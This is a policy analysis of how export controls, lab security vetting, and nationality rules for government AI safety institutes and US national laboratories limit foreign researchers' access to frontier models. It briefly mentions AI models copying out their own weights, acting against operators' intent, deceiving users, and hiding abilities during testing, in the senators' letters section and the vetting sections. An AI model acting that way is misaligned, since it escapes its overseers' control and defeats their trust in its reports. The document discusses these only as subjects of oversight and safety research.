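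The Daily Herald warned at the time that the limit on foreign employees could upend work at Anthropic. No public account seems to confirm that any particular safety project stopped or was delayed. Under the order, a British researcher on an H-1B who was studying Fable 5's internals would have had to stop or wait for a licence, but could have continued the same work on an older model. If some of the engineers who knew Fable 5's safeguards best were foreign, the order also kept them from using the model the government wanted repaired.

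Anthropic could have applied for licences for individual employees, but Khawam and Schnabel note that each deemed-export application covers only one person, and at BIS's usual pace a decision would have taken longer than the negotiations. The negotiations restored foreign employees' access to Mythos 5 in 14 days and to Fable 5 in 18. That is a short interruption for a permanent employee, but a visiting fellow with a three-month project on one of the models would have lost up to a fifth of the placement.

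### The reported plan for an industry-wide bar

Before the dispute over Fable 5 began, some officials had floated barring foreign employees at all US labs from frontier models, according to a report in The Information summarised by Khawam and Schnabel. Companies objected, and the White House left the idea out of its executive order of 2 June. The Anthropic letter ten days later revived fears of such a ban, judging by The Information's headline *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*.

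OpenAI was among the companies that lobbied. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that weekend that OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that America's lead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The State of AI, which relays this from The Information, adds that Kwon found the situation hard to interpret and did not yet know what the order meant for other companies. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the argument, since a general bar would have kept part of its workforce from using its models.

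If officials discussed the reported plan before 2 June, they can't have been reacting to Amazon's warning about a model that Anthropic released a week later. At least some of them seem to have seen foreign staff as a security problem in their own right. The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one outlet's reporting and no draft of the proposal appears to be public. The government's behaviour in June is also evidence against this interpretation. A week before the letter to Anthropic, it issued a security memorandum offering AI companies help with vetting staff, and when it relaxed the order, it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees before it restored public access.

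On the night of the order, Semafor predicted that if the order reflected actual policy, other labs would face the same restrictions, and developing frontier models might become illegal because so many foreigners work on them. The government withdrew the order before anyone could test that prediction. Mayer Brown thinks BIS may only have wanted to control what these two models could do in a cyberattack. The firm says that on a broader reading of the letter, any lab might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems.

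### Developments up to December 2026

No other lab is known to have received a similar letter, and no later order, rule or published company agreement appears to limit foreign employees' access to models. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. That arrangement reportedly concerned which customers could use the model, not which OpenAI employees could work on it.

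The rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November, doesn't restrict them either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's licence requirement for data centres depends on where the customer company or its parent is headquartered.

The same rule formally repealed the January 2025 control on model weights, so labs no longer have to worry that officials might start enforcing it. But the repeal presumably also ended that control's exemption for permanent foreign employees. If BIS sends another is-informed letter, a lab won't be able to cite a standing rule on weights as evidence that the government meant to exempt its foreign employees.

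Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so companies could see in advance which models concern the government. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish rules on when foreign employees need a licence and how labs should vet them. They note that the June settlement covered only two models and warn that the government could take similar action against any lab's future models.

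Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that it did so to comply with the order. If Anthropic can now identify its foreign users, it could obey another such order without switching a model off for Americans. It would then lose less business, and American customers would have less reason to press for a quick end to the restrictions, but foreign employees would still be locked out.

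## Security screening inside frontier labs

A frontier lab can keep an employee away from a model without an order from the Commerce Department. It decides whom to hire, which systems each person can open and what to find out about them first. At a minimum, export law bars the lab from showing controlled technology to a foreign person who lacks a required licence. Employment law limits how much further the lab can go in screening and restricting its staff.

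### What a lab can check, and when

Before it makes an offer, a lab can ask whether an applicant is allowed to work in the United States and whether they will need a visa. If the job involves controlled technology, it can also ask whether the applicant counts as a foreign person and, if so, of which country. It can read the person's papers and call past employers. California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, generally makes employers wait until after a conditional offer to ask about criminal convictions. Federal law stops most private companies from giving applicants lie-detector tests, which US intelligence agencies use routinely.

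After someone starts work, the lab can monitor company devices, look for unusual downloads and repeat its checks when the person moves to a more sensitive project. It has much less access to the employee's private life. For example, employers in California generally can't demand the password to a personal social media account.

Instead of dismissing an employee it has doubts about, a lab can keep the person off one project, let them query a model without being able to copy it, or require a colleague to approve each use. Even a partial restriction can be serious for an alignment researcher, who may keep the job but lose access to the only model on which the research makes sense.

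### The parts of a technology control plan

A technology control plan is an employer's written rules on who may reach controlled technology and how it logs and screens access. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. Khawam and Schnabel want every frontier lab whose foreign staff might reach controlled information to have one. BIS looks for six parts:

- Management commitment means that senior executives take responsibility for the plan. At a lab, the person in charge needs enough authority to delay a research project.
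- Physical security covers rooms and buildings. Meta's superintelligence team works in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, as Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relates from a Financial Times investigation.
- Information security covers accounts, files and logs. Most industries record who opened a stored file, but a model can generate controlled information that was in no file, so Khawam and Schnabel recommend logging prompts and answers.
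- Personnel screening determines who gets access to what.
- Training teaches staff, among other things, that a conversation at a whiteboard can be an export.
- Self-evaluation means that the employer audits its own plan, for instance by checking whether people who changed teams still have their old permissions.

Logs of prompts and answers discourage misuse and give the lab evidence if it has to report a violation. But a complete log of a dangerous-capability test, such as a biological-weapons evaluation, contains the answers that the lab wants few people to see, so the lab also has to vet anyone who reads the log.

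A plan doesn't replace a licence, but BIS can require the plan's safeguards as a condition of granting one. Khawam and Schnabel expect that most employees will never need controlled information. If they are right, a good plan would limit licence applications to a few jobs.

### Vetting in proportion to access

Khawam and Schnabel propose that the depth of a check should depend on the harm someone could do with the access the job requires. The US government grades its own positions the same way.

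| Access | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status and government lists of restricted parties |
| Querying unreleased models, or running weapons-related or cyber evaluations | A deeper review of substantive foreign contacts |
| Moving raw model weights or disabling a model's safeguards | The most rigorous scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting for the most sensitive roles |

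A list check compares a name with lists of people and organisations under sanctions or export restrictions. It is quick, but common names can produce false matches.

The contacts review comes from an ITAR provision that the State Department wrote for foreign organisations that receive American defence technology. As in the EAR's screening of employees at foreign offices, a reviewer looks for ties such as regular travel to certain countries, financial links or continuing contact with their citizens. A lab in San Francisco can use the same method, but passing the review wouldn't exempt its employee from a US licence requirement.

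For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the federal guidelines for deciding security clearances, which cover foreign influence, preference for another country and financial vulnerability, among other subjects. An official who loses a clearance normally gets reasons and a chance to appeal, whereas a private employer generally owes its staff neither. A lab also couldn't copy the government's whole questionnaire, because it includes questions about mental health that disability law generally stops private employers from asking before they make an offer.

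### Where alignment researchers fall

Alignment researchers would probably face stricter vetting under this scheme than many of the lab's commercial staff. An engineer who maintains the billing system needs only the status and list checks. The lab also reviews the foreign contacts of researchers who question an unreleased model to find out whether it deceives its users, or who test whether it can help with a nerve agent.

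Interpretability researchers are harder to assign to a vetting level because their access to model weights varies. A contacts review seems enough for those who study the model's internal activity through a server that never lets them copy the weights. Those who can load the weights onto machines they control need the strictest vetting. Safety testers who train a version of a model with its safeguards removed, to learn the worst it could do, would also need it.

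A lab can reduce vetting by changing its tools. Better tools would especially help visiting fellows, whose placements are too short for a long investigation.

For Chinese citizens, access under the proposal depends on citizenship as well as individual checks. Some licence exceptions let employers release controlled technology to citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers China. The State Department's policy under the ITAR is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, and labs can't always predict whether a model's answer will count as defence data. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may have to exclude some employees from work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, but not from working with the model generally. A Chinese citizen without permanent residence could pass every personal check and still be unable to join a chemical-weapons evaluation.

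### What the labs disclose about their own practice

Labs publish more about how they protect weights than about how they vet people. In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections for its most capable models, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems holding them. Both measures apply to employees regardless of nationality.

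The policy behind these protections did not fully cover insiders. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of quietly dropping a commitment to strong insider-threat protection at this level, which the company calls ASL-3. Anthropic's revised policy did say that the ASL-3 standard excluded sophisticated insiders, so readers could find the change. But the exclusion covered people who already had access to systems that process the weights, and some alignment researchers have that access.

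Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, and that it has hired from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. In its filing before going public in November 2026, the company said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to try. It also warned that governments or competitors could pressure employees after they join, which a single check at hiring would miss.

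OpenAI hired a former FBI official, Aristedes Mahairas, to lead corporate security in August 2025, and has also recruited from the CIA. Its offices have turnstiles, closed-off project areas, and different access rules for rooms where staff meet outsiders. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room, according to the Associated Press's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

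Security appears to have been looser two years earlier. The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from the consultancy Gladstone AI had found minimal precautions at AI companies and experiments being run on laptops without proper supervision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo blames weak incentives. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, and it falls behind competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. That argument also applies to vetting, since a lab that takes two months to investigate a candidate may lose them to one that takes a week.

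None of these disclosures shows how many people a lab has refused, which foreign contacts it considers disqualifying, or whether Chinese-born staff fail its checks more often than others.

### The Grassley and Banks letters

In April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Jim Banks wrote to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI seeking some of these figures. They were concerned that China was targeting American AI technology through state-backed programmes, corporate infiltration and coercion, according to the committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* reported that they were focusing on insiders as well as hackers.

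The nine letters contained the same nine questions, reproduced in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The senators asked how many people had direct or indirect privileged access to model weights or closely related assets. They then asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them had such access, and how that number had changed over time. They also asked which jobs, if any, the company considered too sensitive for a Chinese national to hold.

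To explain their concern, Grassley and Banks cited a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets and an April 2025 report. The report said that China's security ministry targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and pressures those with family or money in China. A count of Chinese nationals is a poor measure of this risk because it includes permanent residents, who need no export licence, and leaves out naturalised Americans whose parents live in China.

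The senators also asked whether a company would tell the government if one of its models tried to copy out its own weights or acted against its operator's intent in a way that threatened national security. Alignment researchers study this behaviour, and some of the people best able to answer the question may be among the Chinese nationals the senators wanted to count.

The letters asked for replies by 26 May, although Axios gave the date as 20 May. None of the nine companies appears to have published a reply. They may have replied privately, since publishing a breakdown of Chinese staff by access to model weights would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach.

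### The government's offer to help with vetting

On 5 June 2026, a week before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it covers military and intelligence use of AI, but one paragraph requires the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint security research and help with personnel vetting.

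The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes that the arrangement is voluntary for companies. The agencies also have discretion. They had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships, but could do so without vetting anyone.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that, under the offer, an agency could check a candidate against classified information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. A company on its own might never learn that a candidate has links to a foreign intelligence service. But the lab couldn't test the recommendation, and a candidate who lost a job because of mistaken identity might never find out why.

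There is no public report of any agency vetting a lab employee under the memorandum, though agencies may have started without announcing it. On 30 November, almost two months after the deadline, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat lab security as a national-security responsibility rather than a business decision left to companies.

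### Discrimination by origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is one of two federal statutes that limit how a lab can use information about nationality. It bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. A lab therefore can't normally reject a Canadian citizen because they were born in Shanghai. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that the ban doesn't cover citizenship as such, but an employer can't use a citizenship rule as a pretext for excluding people by national origin.

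The Immigration and Nationality Act bars many employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not workers on H-1B or O-1A visas. Some courts have allowed foreign workers to sue under an 1866 civil-rights law instead.

Both statutes make exceptions for security. Under Title VII, an employer can reject someone who doesn't meet a security requirement that the government has imposed on the job under a statute or executive order. The citizenship rule allows an employer to discriminate by citizenship where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A company's own security policy doesn't qualify for either exception. Help under NSPM-11 might not qualify either, because a voluntary partnership doesn't obviously impose a requirement on any job.

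A lab can keep a Chinese citizen on an H-1B away from technology it has no licence to share with them. It can't cite export law to refuse the same access to a Chinese citizen with a green card, because it needs no licence to share technology with permanent residents. If a company had told Grassley and Banks that it closed certain jobs to all Chinese nationals, it might have had to defend each of those decisions in court.

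The Justice Department has pursued employers that it believed were applying export rules too strictly. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the department found that the company had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during export checks. The department sued SpaceX the same year, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying by wrongly claiming that export law barred it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

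A contacts review avoids an explicit nationality test but still carries some legal risk. Title VII also lets employees challenge a neutral rule that disproportionately excludes people of one origin, and the employer must then show that the job requires it. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to stop giving priority to such cases, but employees can still bring their own. A lab could defend a detailed review more easily for the few people who can copy model weights than for its whole research staff, which is another reason to match the depth of vetting to each person's access.

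### California's rules on investigative reports

Many companies hire outside investigators for background checks. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act then requires the employer to describe the inquiry to the candidate in writing, get written permission and offer a copy of the report.

In *Stealth Stealing*, Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a California law effectively prevents companies from checking staff for foreign influence, because it would require them to share counterintelligence assessments with the people assessed, which they shouldn't do. Lyons is a former CIA officer and co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. Lyons gave the example of a technology company that cannot know that a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military. Lyons asked Congress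 to override the California law and give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence.

The objection has some force, because a spy who reads the report learns what the investigators know and perhaps how they found it. But the California law already relaxes its notice and consent rules when an employer orders a report because it suspects someone of wrongdoing, so the problem mainly affects routine checks. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also generally requires an employer to give candidates a copy of an outside report before rejecting them because of it, so overriding the state law alone would not keep the report secret from those candidates.

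Khawam and Schnabel prefer a narrower override that would remove protections only for applicants to defined sensitive AI jobs. Those applicants would still lose their best chance to correct an error, unless Congress added another way to appeal.

### Whether screening drives researchers away

Critics of screening by origin say that it makes labs lose people they want to keep. Khawam and Schnabel argue that foreign researchers will go elsewhere if American labs become unwilling to hire them or signal that their work will be restricted. In a related argument about federal research grants, the Federation of American Scientists says that applicants whom the government rejects over their affiliations still have their ideas, and that a rare unscrupulous one might offer them to a hostile government. The same reasoning applies to labs, because a researcher who loses access doesn't forget how the lab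 trains its models. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often anyone behaves this way.

Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic is the clearest documented case of a researcher leaving a lab over its stance on China. Yao, a physicist, joined in October 2024 and worked on research for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40% of the decision to leave to Anthropic's statements about China, especially an announcement that called it an "adversarial nation". The other 60% involved internal matters that Yao couldn't discuss. Yao thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with the description.

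Yao doesn't mention screening or loss of access, so the account supports the narrower claim that a company's public language can help drive out someone it has already cleared and trusted. Yao then joined Google DeepMind, another American-owned lab. A different researcher with the same name left OpenAI for Tencent, a Chinese company. A careless background check could confuse the two, and a candidate who never saw the results couldn't correct the mistake.

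Khawam and Schnabel respond to the complaint by proposing that screening decisions depend on a person's contacts and conduct wherever export law allows. Lyons shares part of that aim but wants much tougher enforcement. In testimony, Lyons urges Congress to target the Chinese party-state and calls Chinese nationals "often the first victims" of its pressure. Lyons would make it a crime to knowingly take money from organisations that the US government had designated as part of an espionage system. Employers could then look for that specific act and dismiss someone for it. Lyons would also protect researchers who report that China is coercing them.

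A contacts review, however, could flag both an employee who takes secret pay from a military university and one who has parents in Shanghai, though only the first is a matter of conduct. A lab that ignored family ties would overlook a kind of pressure that Lyons and the two senators consider common, but refusing access because of them would exclude many Chinese-born researchers who had done nothing wrong. The lab could instead give employees with such ties a confidential way to report threats, and require a second person to approve any copying of weights. The approval rule would also guard against an American colleague whose gambling debts left them open to pressure.

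## Who may work at government safety institutes

Government safety institutes often can't hire foreign researchers, because many countries reserve civil-service jobs mainly for their own citizens. A foreign researcher who is eligible for the job may still need a security clearance, which has its own conditions on citizenship or residence. Private labs, by contrast, can usually hire a foreign researcher first and decide later what to show them.

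### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science ministry, so its permanent staff are civil servants. The ordinary civil-service rules admit British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, people with permanent residence or EU settled status, and a few other groups. AISI applies these rules only to non-technical jobs, according to its *Careers* page. For technical jobs, it can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. The legal basis is probably the Aliens' Employment Act 1955, which lets a minister approve a foreigner with exceptional qualifications for a government post.

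An American interpretability researcher could therefore join a technical team straight from California but couldn't take a policy job in the same office. An Indian researcher could do either, because India belongs to the Commonwealth. The American would qualify for the policy job after getting permanent residence.

Some AISI jobs also require national security vetting. The residence periods below are the institute's general guidance.

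| Check | What it is for | UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | Identity, work history, right to work and criminal record | No fixed period |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Jobs with access to people, places or information that terrorists might target | 2 years or more |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to secret material | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to top-secret material | 10 years or more |

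Individual jobs can have stricter requirements. For at least one engineering post that needs SC clearance, candidates should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years.

### How a clearance works

Candidates can't apply for British clearance on their own. The usual sequence for SC is:

1. The institute makes a conditional offer, completes the baseline checks and sponsors the application.
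2. The candidate fills in a questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, relatives and finances.
3. Vetting officers search police, credit and Security Service (MI5) records. They may interview the candidate if something is unclear.
4. The officers grant or refuse clearance, or report that they don't have enough information to decide.
5. After clearance, the employee must report changes such as a new partner, and officers repeat the checks periodically.

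For DV, an investigator also interviews the candidate at length about their private life, money and loyalties, and speaks to people who know them.

A strong candidate who has lived in Britain only briefly can fail at the third step. Someone who arrived from Berkeley six months ago has hardly any British records, and vetting officers often can't get equivalent records from abroad. Officers may find nothing against the candidate and still be unable to grant clearance. If that person moved to London in September 2026, they would reach two years' residence in 2028, five in 2031 and the ten usually needed for DV in 2036.

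British citizens who have worked abroad can have the same problem, but officers have some discretion. For one DV vacancy, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asks candidates without ten years' UK residence to explain where they lived and why. A doctorate at a well-known foreign university is presumably easier to verify than several years of freelance work in different countries.

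In the United States, normally only citizens can get a security clearance. An agency can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access to classified material, but not to top-secret information. Investigators also have trouble checking the years a citizen has spent abroad.

### The US center and its parent agency

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency. Under a 1976 executive order, most federal civil-service jobs are open only to US citizens and nationals. An agency that can't find a qualified citizen may be able to appoint a foreigner, but Congress's annual spending laws bar it from paying most foreigners who work in the continental United States. The exceptions include some refugees and permanent residents who are seeking citizenship. A Canadian who tests models for OpenAI on an O-1A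 visa therefore generally can't take a staff job doing the same work at CAISI.

NIST has long worked around this by hosting guests. Its *Foreign Guest Researcher Program* lets foreign researchers work directly with agency staff without becoming employees. Physics Today (2026) reports that NIST has about 3,360 employees and 4,140 visiting associates at its two main campuses. The associates include Americans, so the figures don't show how much NIST depends on foreigners.

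In early 2026 NIST appeared to restrict this route. At a staff meeting on 4 February, a laboratory director confirmed a three-year limit for foreigners, including time already spent there, several researchers told Physics Today. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) described a time limit for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and senior-level reviews of their access agreements. Its sources at the agency feared that hundreds of scientists would have to leave.

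A science doctorate in America commonly takes five to seven years, so a student who started one at NIST would have to finish it elsewhere. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) made the same objection in a letter to the agency. NIST did not address the scientists' concerns but said the policy was meant to protect American science, Boulder Reporting Lab found.

Researchers had little information except rumours. In Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens*, a graduate student says supervisors were telling colleagues from abroad to look for other jobs. On 6 March the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, told staff by email that there was no ban on any nationality "nor any mandated time limit or cap". Boulder Reporting Lab interpreted this as a retreat. The email may have come too late for anyone who had already accepted a job elsewhere.

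The dispute centred on physics, but CAISI is part of the same agency, so a cap could affect its guests too. A three-month visit would have been well within the limit, but a foreign doctoral student developing ways to measure deception in models might have needed to stay longer than it allowed.

Guest status can also conflict with a researcher's visa. The National Academies' *Visa Options for International Research Associates/Fellows* (2025) explains that research associates placed at federal laboratories through the academies' programmes are guests, not employees, so they can't hold an H-1B or O-1 during the placement. A researcher with an O-1A would have to change status, usually to a J-1, to take a placement. NIST's postdoctoral programme with the academies accepts only US citizens.

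### The EU AI Office and other institutes

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules on the most capable models. It employs many of its technical specialists as contract staff for fixed terms. They must be citizens of an EU country unless the Commission authorises an exception. Permanent residence isn't enough, so a British researcher who has lived in Brussels for 15 years would still need an exception.

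Several other governments have placed their institutes in universities or research agencies, where civil-service nationality rules have less effect.

| Country | Where the work takes place | General position on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Industry ministry, National Research Council and universities | Citizens and permanent residents have preference for most advertised government jobs |
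| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Agency staff aren't civil servants, so the civil-service bar doesn't automatically apply |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Foreigners can generally hold research posts with a work pass |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Staff aren't civil servants, so foreigners aren't automatically excluded |
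| India | Universities and other partner institutions | The host institution's rules apply |

Individual jobs can carry extra conditions, especially if they involve sensitive information. Canada usually requires five years of verifiable background for basic government access and ten for secret clearance. Japan introduced clearances for sensitive economic information in May 2025, and the checks cover the nationality of a candidate's close relatives.

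Hosting an institute at a university makes recruitment easier but can leave it with weaker ties to the intelligence agencies. A researcher in Singapore might never see the threat reports that AISI's cleared staff can read.

### Secondments, contracts and grants

An institute that can't hire someone may still be able to use their work. AISI offers secondments and consulting contracts as well as ordinary jobs. On a secondment, a university or company lends the institute a researcher and often keeps paying their salary. A secondment can avoid a nationality rule for permanent staff, but it doesn't avoid vetting, because the need for clearance depends on what the person will see.

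Outside contracts let an institute divide a project. For example, a foreign specialist could write the software that runs a biological-weapons test and check it with harmless questions. Cleared staff would then add the sensitive questions and read the answers. The specialist would never see whether the test worked on the sensitive questions, so any faults would take longer to fix.

The EU AI Office has used contracts on a larger scale, seeking about €9 million of outside help in 2025 to assess risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI. The citizenship rule for its contract staff doesn't cover suppliers' employees, though individual contracts can impose security conditions. CAISI can also make research agreements with companies, whose foreign employees can contribute from their own offices if export rules allow.

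Grants avoid the problem best, because researchers can stay in their own countries. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from several governments, companies and charities, and offered researchers up to £1 million each. Its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, and none of the recipients needed to become British civil servants.

Grant holders don't automatically get the access to unreleased models that AISI's staff have. That matters little to a mathematician working on the theory of oversight, but it could rule out a project on whether a new model hides its abilities during testing. Governments can also run joint tests, in which each institute uses its own cleared staff.

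### The dispute over US national laboratories

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers and much of America's expertise on nuclear weapons, which makes them useful for testing AI for dangerous capabilities. They also employ and host thousands of foreigners. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use the laboratories' data and computers for AI-driven science.

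On 13 January 2026, 11 Republican senators asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to ban Chinese nationals from every laboratory site and from all laboratory information and technology. *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) reproduces the letter. The Energy Department had approved access for about 3,200 Chinese nationals in the 2024 fiscal year, not counting permanent residents. The senators argued that vetting couldn't solve the problem because there were too many people to check, and because China hid its links to researchers and could compel even innocent scientists to share information.

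The Department of Energy doesn't seem to have answered the letter publicly. A month earlier, its counterintelligence chief, Jay Tilden, had set out a different approach, telling a House subcommittee that the department should base access on risk and avoid blanket prohibitions, and that skilled foreign scientists were "crucial to win the race on AI" (*Testimony of Jay Tilden*, 2025). In July 2026, the department told another House committee that it viewed research security "with the utmost gravity" (*Protecting American Innovation*, 2026), a phrase Tilden had also used.

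The Department of Energy issued new access rules on 31 March 2026. *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) tightens the system but keeps case-by-case decisions at most laboratories. Approval for citizens of China and other listed countries lasts at most two years at a time, compared with four for most other foreigners doing non-sensitive work.

Chinese citizens face extra steps if their work involves technology the department has marked as restricted. The local federal office must first agree to pursue the request, and the laboratory must explain how it would benefit the United States. Counterintelligence staff then investigate the person, and an under secretary or a deputy makes the final decision. Researchers who use some of the department's shared scientific facilities under a user agreement are exempt from these steps.

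The rules are much stricter at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear-weapons laboratories. Since April 2025 a statute has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from their non-public areas. Ambrose (2024) notes that US permanent residents are exempt, but the Energy Department's new order does not repeat this exemption. The energy secretary can waive the ban for an individual but, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, must notify Congress at least 30 days before the person enters and certify that they won't receive classified data.

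Berkeley Lab (2026) shows how the system works at a laboratory that doesn't design weapons. Candidates with ties to a listed country need approval before they start, even for remote work. The laboratory asks for 60 days to get this approval and can't speed it up. Officials review each foreign employee again every two years, and approval at Berkeley doesn't carry over to another laboratory.

Unlike US export law, Berkeley Lab counts green-card holders as foreign, and it also considers country of birth. A Chinese-born Canadian could therefore need advance approval there, although they would count as Canadian under the EAR. Researchers who have become US citizens are exempt from the programme, wherever they were born.

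Cotton and fellow senator Mike Lee wrote to Wright again on 23 June. Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026) gives figures for the 2025 fiscal year: about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. One person may appear in more than one category, so adding the figures could overstate the number of people. The figures also don't show how many worked on AI, or how many had access to anything sensitive.

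The senators have also proposed the GATE Act, which would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories. Permanent residents would be exempt, according to PolicySoup's *GATE Act of 2025*. In June, Senator Mike Lee's office blamed Democrats for blocking the bill in committee, in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). A House version followed in August. It would revoke existing access but let the energy secretary grant waivers where the benefits outweighed the risks, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

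Some of the evidence for tougher rules concerns joint papers rather than access to laboratories. AP's *China exploits US-funded research on nuclear technology, a congressional report says* describes a House investigation that found more than 4,300 papers, published over two years, by department-funded scientists and Chinese collaborators. About half involved researchers linked to China's military or defence industry. Those figures raise concerns about what the department funds, but a ban on entering laboratories wouldn't stop an American scientist from writing a paper with someone in Beijing.

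### Access to secrets and the loss of expertise

The best argument for strict hiring rules is that some tests require secret knowledge. To judge whether a model has given useful advice on designing a nuclear weapon, an evaluator has to know which details are correct, and many of those details are classified. Intelligence agencies also won't brief people who lack clearance on a foreign group's plans. If some team members can't attend these briefings, the institute has to keep separate files and meetings, and the uncleared researchers may design tests for the wrong threat.

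This argument covers only part of an institute's work. In 2025 the Commerce Department assigned CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, and most research on interpretability or deception doesn't require access to government secrets. A citizenship rule for every post also excludes noncitizens from this work.

At a February 2025 hearing, Senator Martin Heinrich said that international students earn 60% of America's computer-science doctorates. The transcript, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), gives no separate figure for AI safety. If the share is similar there, an institute that can hire only citizens can recruit from roughly four in ten new doctoral graduates, and must compete for them with labs that pay far more.

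Paul Dabbar, a former energy under secretary, proposed at the same hearing that the Senate consider extending the weapons-laboratory ban to all 17 laboratories. He said Chinese employees had taken inventions home to commercialise them. Such cases justify controls on valuable work, but they don't show that every Chinese researcher at every laboratory poses the same risk. In October 2025, more than 750 academics and senior university staff asked Congress for "very careful and targeted measures" instead of broad limits on collaboration.

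AISI's approach seems a better fit for alignment research because the institute can hire foreign specialists and require clearance only for jobs that need it. Its weakness is the residence requirement for clearance, which might keep a new arrival on unclassified projects for years while less technically skilled colleagues who have lived in Britain longer run the most sensitive tests.

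## How knowledge leaks and what nationality rules would stop

Limiting what foreign staff can see protects a lab's secrets only if some of them would otherwise leak those secrets. Secrets also get out through hackers, customers, suppliers and American employees, and nationality rules do little to stop those leaks.

### What can leak, and by which routes

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) divides AI companies' secrets into the models themselves and the algorithms, data and hardware used to make them. Toner leads CSET and was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

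Model weights are the most valuable thing that can leak. Anyone who copies them gets the model's abilities without paying for the training, and can then modify the model. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, so stealing it is difficult but possible.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished know-how about designing and training models. Toner notes that such a secret may fit in a single sentence. A hacker can find it in a company's chat messages, and a researcher can take it to a new job without copying anything.

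Training data include ratings of a model's answers and examples that people have written for particular uses. Chip designs are also sensitive, but a thief can do little with them without access to an advanced factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs nearly all of those.

The table shows whether limits on foreign staff would help against each combination of secret and route.

| Secret | Insider copies files | Intrusion | Distillation | Job change | Publication |
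|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if the insider is foreign | Rarely | No, it can't copy weights | No, nobody can memorise them | No |
| Algorithmic secrets | Yes, if the insider is foreign | Rarely | No | Only if the limit applies before a foreign researcher learns them | No |
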